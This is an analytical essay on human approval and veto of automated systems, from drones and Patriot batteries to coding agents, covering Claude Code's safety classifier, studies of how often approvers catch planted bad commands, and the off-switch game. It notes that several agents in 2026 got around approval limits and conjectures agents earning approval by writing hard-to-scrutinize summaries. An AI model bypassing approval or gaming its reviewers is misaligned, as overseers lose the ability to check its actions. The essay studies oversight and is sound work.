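Now suppose the drone gives the engineer 30 seconds to veto a route, but she needs a minute to understand it. She can't identify a bad plan in time to veto it, so every bad plan runs, compared with 60% when the window was long enough. Under consent, she would still let through only 10%, because the drone waits while she reads. If she can understand half of the plans within the window, she catches 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the bad ones, and 80% run.

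She could instead pause any plan she notices and then read it. Bad plans would again run 60% of the time, because she would never see half of them and would misjudge another 10%. Half of the good plans would be delayed by a minute or so while she read them. That delay is minor where a pause does no harm, so a short veto window should come with a pause button as well as a cancel button.

A supervisor needs time to switch tasks and respond, as well as to understand the plan. Sheridan considers a future in which automation watches for possible collisions between aircraft and alerts an air traffic controller. The controller would have to drop an unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, decide what to do and communicate it to the aircraft. If the engineer takes 15 seconds to notice the drone, 40 to understand its plan and 10 to reply, a 60-second window is too short, even though it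 looks generous to a designer who measured only reading time.

A person can also watch closely and still miss the moment to intervene. Sheridan's example is Asiana Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. After the pilot disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle, the autothrottle changed to a mode in which it doesn't control airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer all failed to notice the change. The plane slowed and hit the seawall. A veto would have been useless to them for most of the descent because they didn't know the mode had changed.

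### How many systems can one person supervise?

The engineer examined half of all plans because the example needed a number, but her workload can supply a more realistic one. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can effectively control:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time is how long each intervention takes. Suppose each drone flies by itself for 270 seconds and then needs a new plan, which takes the engineer 30 seconds to check. Fan-out is 270 ÷ 30 + 1 = 10, because nine other drones can be flying while she deals with one.

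Suppose the roads department gives her 20 drones. At full speed they produce 240 plans an hour, and she can check 120. Under consent, each drone spends half of every hour waiting for her. Under exception, with a 30-second veto window, all the drones keep flying, and at least half of the plans run unread. The drones fly twice as much under exception, but she can't check any more plans, so the extra flights are unchecked.

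Even ten drones is optimistic, because the engineer would be busy every second. Mitchell and colleagues cite research suggesting that operators shouldn't spend more than 70% of their time interacting with the machines, so seven would be a more sensible limit.

The formula also leaves out waiting. People can work on only one complicated problem at a time, so a drone may have to wait while the engineer finishes with another. It may also wait because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Mitchell and colleagues therefore add both delays to the interaction time:

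fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

If a drone typically spends 15 seconds in the queue and 45 seconds unnoticed, fan-out falls from 10 drones to 270 ÷ 90 + 1 = 4, even though the engineer works as fast as before.

Tests with experienced operators show how much the number of drones one person can supervise depends on the job. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) first tested five military reservists, who each monitored the technical health of five simulated drones. They compared 13 readings per drone with a paper checklist, which took about five minutes per drone. With better displays and moderate automation, an experienced operator could monitor up to 15 drones. But when operators also had to manage the missions and cameras, the limit was three.

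A company that reads "one person can supervise 15 drones" should therefore ask what the person was checking. An operator can spot an overheating engine by glancing at a red number. Judging whether a plan makes sense is much more like managing a mission, for which the limit was three drones. Porat and colleagues later studied teams, which generally performed better than one operator with the same number of drones. One operator did better when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team had to spend time coordinating.

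### Consent and exception in experiments

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception in a simulated search for targets, with each person supervising one, two or four aircraft. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, people performed best and were most aware of the situation under management by consent, though they didn't always find it less work. Manual control got sharply worse as the number of aircraft rose.

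A later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no significant difference between consent and exception for people supervising two or four aircraft. This may be because, under exception, participants consistently performed the software's announced actions by hand before the time ran out, instead of letting the software act.

A follow-up experiment kept the number of aircraft at four and varied the time people had to override the software. Consent and exception again produced similar performance, but shorter time limits increased workload and worsened performance. This supports the worry about short veto windows and suggests that the length of the window can matter more than the choice between levels 5 and 6, at least when people have few enough aircraft to answer every announcement.

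It isn't clear why people acted before the software did. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these people may not have evaluated the recommendations properly, or may not have trusted the computer. The two explanations have nearly opposite implications for safety, because a person who distrusts the computer might catch a bad recommendation, while one who clicks without evaluating it would carry it out a few seconds before the software would have.

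In Mitchell and colleagues' own experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones on two half-hour missions, one with more changes of plan than the other. Three people worked at each of levels 1, 2, 4 and 6. The experiment can't directly compare consent (level 5) with exception (level 6) because nobody worked at level 5. On the busier mission, people at level 6 scored significantly higher than people at level 4, but not people at levels 1 or 2. Their drones also spent the least time waiting.

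The level 4 software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and suggested delaying some of the targets, but operators tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones and fell behind. Other displays for approving plans could cause the same problem.

The report's detailed results don't adequately support the warning in its executive summary that people using exception destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. The whole experiment produced only eight such mistakes, the differences between levels were not statistically significant, and people under manual control also made relatively many. With three people per level, one careless participant could have produced the pattern.

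The waiting-time measurements are more informative. People's failure to notice that a drone needed them accounted for 63% of the waiting on the quieter mission and 72% on the busier one, so faster decisions would have saved relatively little time. This problem is particularly serious under management by exception, because a person who doesn't notice a plan can't veto it. Under management by consent, an unnoticed plan is delayed but doesn't go ahead.

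A supervisor who notices and reads a plan may still be unable to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues describe a test by Roth and others of an interface for supervising many vehicles. People understood the software's plans but not the reasons for them, so they couldn't tell how well the plans would work or what effect changes would have.

### The loop in weapons policy

Much of the public argument about the two terms concerns weapons. In a November 2012 report, Human Rights Watch called a weapon "human-in-the-loop" if it can select targets and use force only on a human command. A "human-on-the-loop" weapon can do both under the oversight of a person who can override it, and a "human-out-of-the-loop" weapon needs no human input. Human Rights Watch counted out-of-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous, along with on-the-loop weapons whose human supervision is too limited to matter.

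The US Department of Defense issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in the same month and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The definition includes weapons that an operator can monitor and halt, which correspond to on-the-loop supervision. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, which corresponds to in-the-loop supervision.

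By this definition, a missile that guides itself to a target after launch can count as human-in-the-loop even if nobody can call it back, because a person chose the target. Choosing a target is closer to approving a goal than approving a plan.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", not a human in the loop, as many people believe. US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and how to use a weapon, which serves as a standing authorization, without confirming each target. The directive limits this authorization by requiring that the weapon complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. Within those limits, the weapon can act without further input from an operator. If it can't stay within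 them, it must break off or get that input.

The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms from picking new targets for themselves if they lost radio contact. Without such a rule, a jammed signal could move a weapon from level 5 to a level where no human can intervene.

Under the US Defense Department's directive, senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or very large attacks, if they don't target people. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. The 2023 version was still in force in spring 2026, but the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act now requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

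The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because an incoming missile could hit before a human answers. If the system took silence to mean "don't fire", people could die. But the Patriot air defence system, which intercepts missiles, shows what can go wrong.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its two crew. The system had classified the plane as a missile that homes in on radar, and the plane's identification signal had not reached the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. In April, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. By later accounts, the system was tracking a false missile, and the crew had been ordered to make its launchers ready. The crew did so while the system was in automatic mode, so the system fired.

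Mitchell and colleagues place the Patriot's highly automated modes at level 6. The Tornado, however, was lost after people had decided to fire, so a rule requiring their consent would not have saved it. They lacked a source of information independent of the computer that had made the mistake. In the F/A-18 case, the crew gave a command to ready a launcher, which isn't the same as approving a target. A system that can treat one command as both is dangerous at any level of automation.

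Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered enemy missiles. A review by the US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine missiles. If the system had misclassified one sortie in 10,000, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false. The board found that the operators had learned to trust the software. That trust makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but much less when most of what is in the air is friendly.

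### What do the new rules for AI require?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The overseer must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

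For most systems, the article doesn't specify whether oversight should be by consent or by exception. A bank could have an employee confirm every refusal of credit, or let the system refuse applicants while an employee watches and steps in when necessary. Either arrangement could comply if the oversight suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone may act on it, so nobody may act if they don't respond. EU or national law can relax this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation matters because, as with Drexler's critics, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first.

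The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus deals more directly with AI agents. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries developed this statement of research priorities after a meeting in May, and a companion report covers how to manage agents. According to the companion report, people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. The report recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its actions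 in batches or have other AI systems help with oversight.

Singapore's framework for agents lists four reasons for an agent to stop and ask for human approval: high stakes, an irreversible action, unusual behaviour by the agent, and a limit the user has set. Under these rules, a coding agent could edit files while someone watched, but would need approval before deleting a shared branch. This balances risk against delay fairly well, since it reserves approval for cases where a bad plan would do far more harm than a delay. Unusual behaviour is the hardest of the four to apply, because another part of the system has to recognize it.

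The companion report also requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, using mechanisms that the agent can't tamper with. This is essential in on-the-loop supervision, where the stop button is the person's only means of control. An agent that can disable the button is at level 10, regardless of how it is documented. The report includes reversal because stopping an agent doesn't undo harm that has already happened.

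OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user, had a "watch mode" that doesn't fit neatly at level 5 or 6. On sensitive sites such as email, it worked without asking about each step but paused if the user became inactive or left the page, much as some trains stop unless the driver keeps pressing a pedal. This kept the agent from working while the user was away, but it didn't ensure that a user at her desk was paying attention.

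The companion report suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but establishing reliability takes a lot of evidence. If an engineer has carefully checked 100 plans and found nothing wrong, she can be about 95% confident only that fewer than 3% of such plans are bad. To be equally confident that fewer than 1% are bad, she needs roughly 300 faultless plans in a row. The record also covers only the kinds of plan she checked. After 300 faultless bridge inspections in ordinary weather, she can place some trust in a drone's plans for similar inspections, but she should go back to approving its plans if the department sends it to inspect a dam.

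## Do human approvers catch bad plans and actions?

The arithmetic for consent and veto relied on the assumption that the drone's engineer recognized 80% of the bad plans she examined. Real approvers can catch far fewer. In a 2026 study, 1,053 paid testers each encountered one clearly dangerous command during a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it.

The study appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains why Claude Code would, by default, stop asking subscribers on several plans to confirm each command. Auto mode instead uses a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is safe and whether the user authorized it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the comparison, since it also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

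### What does a 97% approval rate prove?

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its requests to take a single action. In March, Anthropic reported 93%. The company attributes the high rate largely to *approval fatigue*, the decline in attention when someone has to approve many things in a row.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers catch bad actions. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 actions are bad. A careful reviewer who refuses all 10, plus 20 harmless actions that looked odd, approves 970, and so does a careless reviewer who refuses one bad action and 29 harmless ones. If only one action in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of actions. So if the approval rate rises from 93% to 97%, users may have become less careful, or the agent may now be proposing fewer bad actions.

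By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, which in effect allows nearly everything, because a Python script can do most of what a shell command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off. These users see so few prompts that reading them carefully makes little difference.

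People treat plans differently from individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents. It makes sense that users would read plans more closely, since a plan arrives once per task, is written in ordinary language, and concerns choices the user probably has opinions about. But a user may also reject a sound plan because she prefers another design, so the 39% measures how often users disagree with plans. Finding out whether they catch bad plans requires knowing which plans were bad.

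### One planted command

Anthropic's study solved this problem for single actions by planting a bad one. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a dangerous command, and the research company running the sessions recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

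The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other figures in this table are calculated from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The table shows that the testers would have added little to the classifier. If either the testers or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. These numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that get past the classifier also tend to get past people.

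Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the testers' decline, but the two figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one planted command. If fast, careless clickers were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, part of the decline reflects their carelessness rather than fatigue.

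### How much weight can the study bear?

Unlike the paid testers, who weren't working on their own code, a developer has a personal reason to stop a command that would wipe her database, and she is more likely to recognize the database's name. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach often looks like sensible problem-solving. The 13.6% is probably too low for an attentive developer on her own project, but nobody can tell from this study by how much.

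The classifier's 89% should also be compared with its results on real actions. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in employees' sessions, and the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they overrepresent actions that people noticed and can't show whether people or the classifier catch more. They are still a better guide than planted commands to what the classifier misses in ordinary work, because a real agent chose the actions while trying to help.

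Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used the results to improve the classifier, whose miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never seen some of the attacks, which makes it less likely that the company had only fixed known weaknesses.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A language model judged that 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand contained seriously harmful actions the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These sessions are closer to everyday use than the test with the planted command, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on riskier systems.

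Even so, these limits don't explain the whole gap. If developers working in their own code caught dangerous commands at four times the testers' rate, they would still catch only about 54%, compared with the 83% of real ones that the classifier caught in March.

That comparison is with someone clicking through prompts. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for a person who reads every action carefully. The August article still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

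### How does the classifier judge an action?

For each action it reviews, the classifier receives what the user has written and what the agent has done or proposes to do. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. The classifier loses some useful information as a result. If an agent proposes to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

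The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. In Anthropic's March tests, this first pass missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions and flagged 8.5% of harmless ones. Anything flagged goes to a slower second pass, in which the model reasons about the case before deciding. With both passes, the classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the real dangerous ones.

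The second pass works out what the action would do. If the agent has written a script and tries to run it, the classifier checks the contents of the script rather than the command that starts it. It compares the action with more than 20 rules about what to block, then with a list of exceptions, and finally checks whether the user's own words authorized it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask a person.

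In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes. The agent treated this as permission for a forced update that overwrites the shared history, and so did the classifier. The classifier has to infer from a few lines of text whether the user would have recognized the action as part of the request, whereas the user knows what she meant by "clean up", even though she may not understand the command. It would therefore make sense for a classifier to question the user only when an action is clearly dangerous but her consent is unclear, and to handle other plainly dangerous cases itself.

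### Does an automated approver count as someone outside?

Approval, as defined at the start, has to come from someone outside the system. Whether a classifier's decision counts as approval depends partly on where we draw the system's boundary, as it did with the drone and its motor controller. If the system is only the agent, the classifier is outside it. The classifier runs separately and can stop the agent, and the agent can't argue with it. If the system is Claude Code as a whole, the classifier is part of it, so its decision doesn't count as approval.

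Approval depends on authority as well as on where the boundary is drawn. When the engineer approves a route, that authorizes it, whereas a classifier only estimates what the user has already authorized. An automated reviewer is therefore an external check on the agent, but its approval does not count as the principal's. The arrangement is closest to a standing authorization in which the vendor has written most of the limits and the classifier enforces them.

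The check is also less independent than it could be, because the classifier that Anthropic described in March was a Claude model, trained by the same company as the agent. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps its mistakes from spreading to the classifier, but two models with similar training may still share blind spots, like Drexler's copied critics.

### Do people do better when they write the rules?

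Users could make the decisions in advance instead of delegating them to a classifier. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of emails, a trip to the airport and evening tidying up. The assistant took or proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked and 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

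One group had to approve or refuse every action. The second group decided only on the ten actions that a language model hadn't cleared in an earlier review. The third group wrote four rules before the day began, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

| | Approve every action | Automatic review first | Own rules |
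|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time spent deciding | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who had to approve each action and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review. The second difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules also did not reliably save time, because people had to spend time writing them.

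The rules did so little because most people used them to postpone the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 133 had a participant's explicit approval, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. "Never" would have been the best rule for private information, since none of the requested tasks needed any. But participants couldn't have known that in advance, so it wasn't foolish for 23 of the 35 to choose "ask".

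It is less clear why they approved so much more than the other groups. Selection explains some of the difference, because the strictest people chose "never" and saw fewer prompts, so more lenient people answered a larger share of them. But the share of overreach blocked, which counts everyone, was also lowest in this group. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk. Yan's data can't confirm this, although participants in all three groups felt similarly in control despite the difference in what they let through.

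The group with automatic review shows what can go wrong when a classifier refers uncertain actions to a person. The classifier referred all seven overreach actions to participants, but only three of the 11 necessary ones. If it had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions. Participants approved 46% of the overreach. The prompts described each action neutrally and made no recommendation, so participants might have done better if the interface had explained why the classifier referred the action. The classifier's task was also fairly easy. Yan cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

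### Why did Yan's participants refuse so much more?

People who had to approve every action refused about 60% of the overreach, more than four times the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused the planted command. The most important difference is probably how often something was wrong. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were overreach, so a participant who had just refused one, such as a lounge pass, had good reason to read the next prompt, while a tester who had approved 40 ordinary commands had little reason to expect the next one to be unusual.

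The prompts were also easier to understand. Participants needed no training to see what was wrong with "Read private messages", while the danger of a shell command can depend on a couple of characters. The study took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue. It also began with eight questions about when an assistant should act, ask or hold back, which would have made participants more wary.

Refusals and approvals also meant somewhat different things in the two studies. Someone can turn down a lounge pass simply because she doesn't want one, and approving overreach in Yan's study wasn't always a mistake. Of the 34 people who approved every action, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. They hadn't asked for the call but may well have been glad of it, and a user who knowingly approves an action has authorized it. For Anthropic's testers, however, approving a dangerous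 command was a mistake.

Real use would probably look more like Anthropic's study, with many prompts and few bad ones. Neither study put the participants' own money or data at risk. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, but this doesn't explain the result, because the gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random.

Rules would also miss more actions in practice than in the experiment, where Yan had decided beforehand which rule covered each action. In a separate test, a language model sorted real software tools into similar categories. A "never" rule based on its labels would have failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered.

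### Can people spot a flawed plan?

In an experiment published in 2001, Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter had 30 airline pilots fly eight simulated descents with automation that needed their consent before it acted. Each descent contained a conflict, either between the goals in air traffic control's instructions or between those instructions and what the automation was about to do. The pilots often missed the conflict and consented, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected.

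*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied plan review with 248 people recruited online. An assistant built on GPT-3.5 wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, and then carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had flaws. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct each action as it came up, do both, or do neither.

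Participants trusted nearly all the plans, including the flawed ones. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 3% to 21% distrusted a flawed plan, depending on the task, while 81% to 97% trusted a sound one. Their trust matched the plan's quality about half the time. Since half the plans were sound, they would have done about as well by trusting all six without reading them.

Letting people edit the plans didn't help much. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, but average plan quality fell slightly, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. Editing did help with a currency exchange in which the assistant had put two transactions into one step, although it could carry out only one action per step. Nobody got the right result without editing, and a little over 10% did with it. But people also spoiled good plans. The assistant set an alarm correctly 95%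 of the time without human involvement, but 75% of the time when people could edit its plan.

These edits are a reason to be cautious in interpreting the rate at which Claude Code's users reject plans (39%), because people can make many changes to plans and still miss most of the flaws. Developers reviewing plans for their own projects presumably do better than strangers reviewing a simulated bank transfer, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how much better.

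Correcting actions during the task was more useful, at least when the mistake was in the actions. For a trip to Japan, the assistant wrote a sound plan and then usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded 6% of the time when it worked alone and 23% of the time when people could step in. Across all the tasks, 235 of the 717 runs with a top-rated plan still ended in the wrong result, and nobody could have prevented those failures by reading the plan.

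GPT-3.5 is out of date, and current agents would carry out such plans far more reliably. The finding about trust is more likely to still apply. He et al. suspect that people trusted the flawed plans because they seemed well organized and plausible, and newer models write at least as fluently.

Clearer displays may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that listed requirements and assumptions, and it barely improved accuracy. Based on their reported averages, people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the whole improvement came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old one. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, so the new display may have reassured them without helping them notice errors.

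### From approving to watching

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users use full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

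Anthropic explains the combination as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs attention. In the terms used for the drone, users move from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision without anyone deciding that they should.

The rise in interruptions is somewhat reassuring, because people who had stopped paying attention altogether wouldn't interrupt. But some of the added interruptions may replace refusals, which aren't possible once the prompts are gone. People also interrupt to add information or because they've changed their minds, so the figure doesn't measure how many bad actions they catch. Those who disliked the tool may have given it up before they became experienced, which would also affect the comparison.

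Someone watching an agent can miss when it needs them, as operators often did with vehicles in the drone experiments. A developer who starts an agent and then leaves is nominally on the loop but isn't supervising it.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this drift is a predictable result of how companies build and deploy agents. (This is Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, not the Mitchell of the drone experiments.) A good approver needs attention, knowledge of the task and a grasp of what the agent is doing. Long sessions wear down her attention, and if the agent does the work for months, she loses the practice that kept her knowledge fresh. As the agent becomes more reliable, she has to step in less often and is less prepared when she must. Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony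 of automation in 1983.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi raise a possibility that didn't come up in Bainbridge's control rooms. Developers may use people's approvals as evidence of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training will favour agents that write them, and people will approve the next round even more easily. The user then becomes a weak point in the training process, because an agent can earn approval by being hard to scrutinize.

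The claim about attention fits the evidence well, while the claim about lost skills is plausible but has less direct support. Some of the evidence for lost skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and some from users' own reports. The studies of approvers described here were too short to show skills fading. The training loop is a conjecture, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it only as a potential problem. It is still a good reason for developers not to treat a click on "approve" as proof that the work was good.

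The paper also answers several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorize as it goes. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper agrees that these would help, but points out that a tired person may not read an explanation and may trust the agent too much because it offered one. The results with the new display give some support to that reply.

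They propose remedies without testing them, and most are old ideas from automation research. One is to make the approver think before she sees the agent's answer. The bridge engineer could sketch her own route before opening the drone's, which would make a detour over the school harder to overlook. This takes time, and people tend to dislike systems that slow them down, so it suits a few important plans better than a stream of small actions.

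The evidence better supports asking less often. An agent can finish a logical piece of work and present all the changes together, after software has checked whatever doesn't require judgment. If approvers' attention is failing by the fiftieth prompt, cutting 200 prompts to ten should do more good than urging them to concentrate. Organizations can also schedule breaks, rotate approvers between jobs and have them regularly do the work without the agent.

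Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi would also choose an approver who doesn't benefit from the approval. A developer who wants a feature finished by evening has a reason to say yes to her own agent that a colleague with no stake in the deadline doesn't have. A second person would be too expensive for most coding sessions, but is easier to justify for a change that could take down a hospital's records.

Finally, an organization can test its approvers by planting errors, as Anthropic did, and counting how many they catch. A few errors are enough if the organization expects a high standard. An engineer who catches 80% of bad plans will miss three planted ones in a row less than 1% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). After three misses in a row, the organization should assume that she has stopped reading and let her rest. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that monitoring approvers is also workplace surveillance,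 and that an employer could use the same record to judge the approvers' performance. Approvers who fear that may learn to recognize planted errors without getting better at catching real ones.

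## Why would a system wait for approval, and how does seeking approval shape its goals?

Coding agents such as Claude Code stop for approval because the software around them makes them. In 2026 several agents found ways around such limits. Once an agent can do that, whether it waits depends on whether waiting helps it achieve its goals. A system that aims only to finish the job has a reason not to ask, because the person might say no. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a system would do better to let a person stop it.

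### The off-switch game

The game has a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can act without asking the human, switch itself off, or propose an action to her and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. For the bridge drone, that means flying a route without asking, dropping the route, or sending it to the engineer and staying on the ground until she answers.

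Let U be the plan's value to the human, with switching the robot off counted as 0. The robot's objective is to maximize U, so its interests don't compete with hers, but it doesn't know U's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models U as drawn at random before the game starts. The human knows the value drawn, while the robot knows only the probability of each possible value.

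A robot that doesn't ask can do no better than max(E[U], 0), where E[U] is the plan's average worth under those probabilities. It acts if the average is positive and switches off if it isn't. If it waits and the human never errs, she approves exactly the plans that are worth more than nothing, and the result is worth E[max(U, 0)] on average. The value of waiting is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

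Suppose the drone has found a low route under the bridge. Its software assigns a 0.8 probability that the route is worth +10 to the roads department and a 0.2 probability that it is worth −30 because the noise would anger everyone living on the bank. Flying without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the engineer stops the flight whenever it would do harm. The value of waiting is therefore 8 − 2 = 6.

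With a perfect approver, this value is never negative, because at worst she agrees with what the robot would have done anyway. The robot waits because it learns about U, which it is trying to increase, from her answer, so it doesn't need an instinct for obedience.

### What if the approver makes mistakes?

Now suppose the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad. She approves good plans with probability 1 − *e* and bad ones with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

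8(1 − *e*) − 6*e* = 8 − 14*e*

This is more than 2, the value of acting, as long as *e* is below 3/7, or about 43%. At 3/7, the drone's software still gives the route a 75% probability of being good after she refuses it, so flying it is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0 on average. Above that error rate, the route looks worth flying even after she refuses it, so asking her is pointless.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool on his own. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show him an off switch. If a person's answers are unrelated to U, the action's value to that person, the system does at least as well by choosing the better of acting and switching itself off as it does by waiting.

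If the engineer refuses a share *f* of good plans and approves a share *m* of bad ones, waiting is worth 8(1 − *f*) − 6*m*. If approval fatigue leads her to approve everything without reading it, then *f* = 0 and *m* = 1, and waiting is worth 2, the same as acting without approval. Asking is then useless, but the drone has no reason to bypass her. Waiting can be worse than acting only if she refuses some good plans.

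Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which people seldom make mistakes that matter a lot. The human approves a plan with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less rational human. With β = 10, the engineer would approve the good route about 73% of the time and the bad one only about 5% of the time, and waiting would be worth about 5.6. The model suits someone who reads every plan and hesitates over close calls. It fits a tired approver badly, because a person who isn't reading will miss a disaster as easily as a nuisance, as most of Anthropic's testers did with the planted command.

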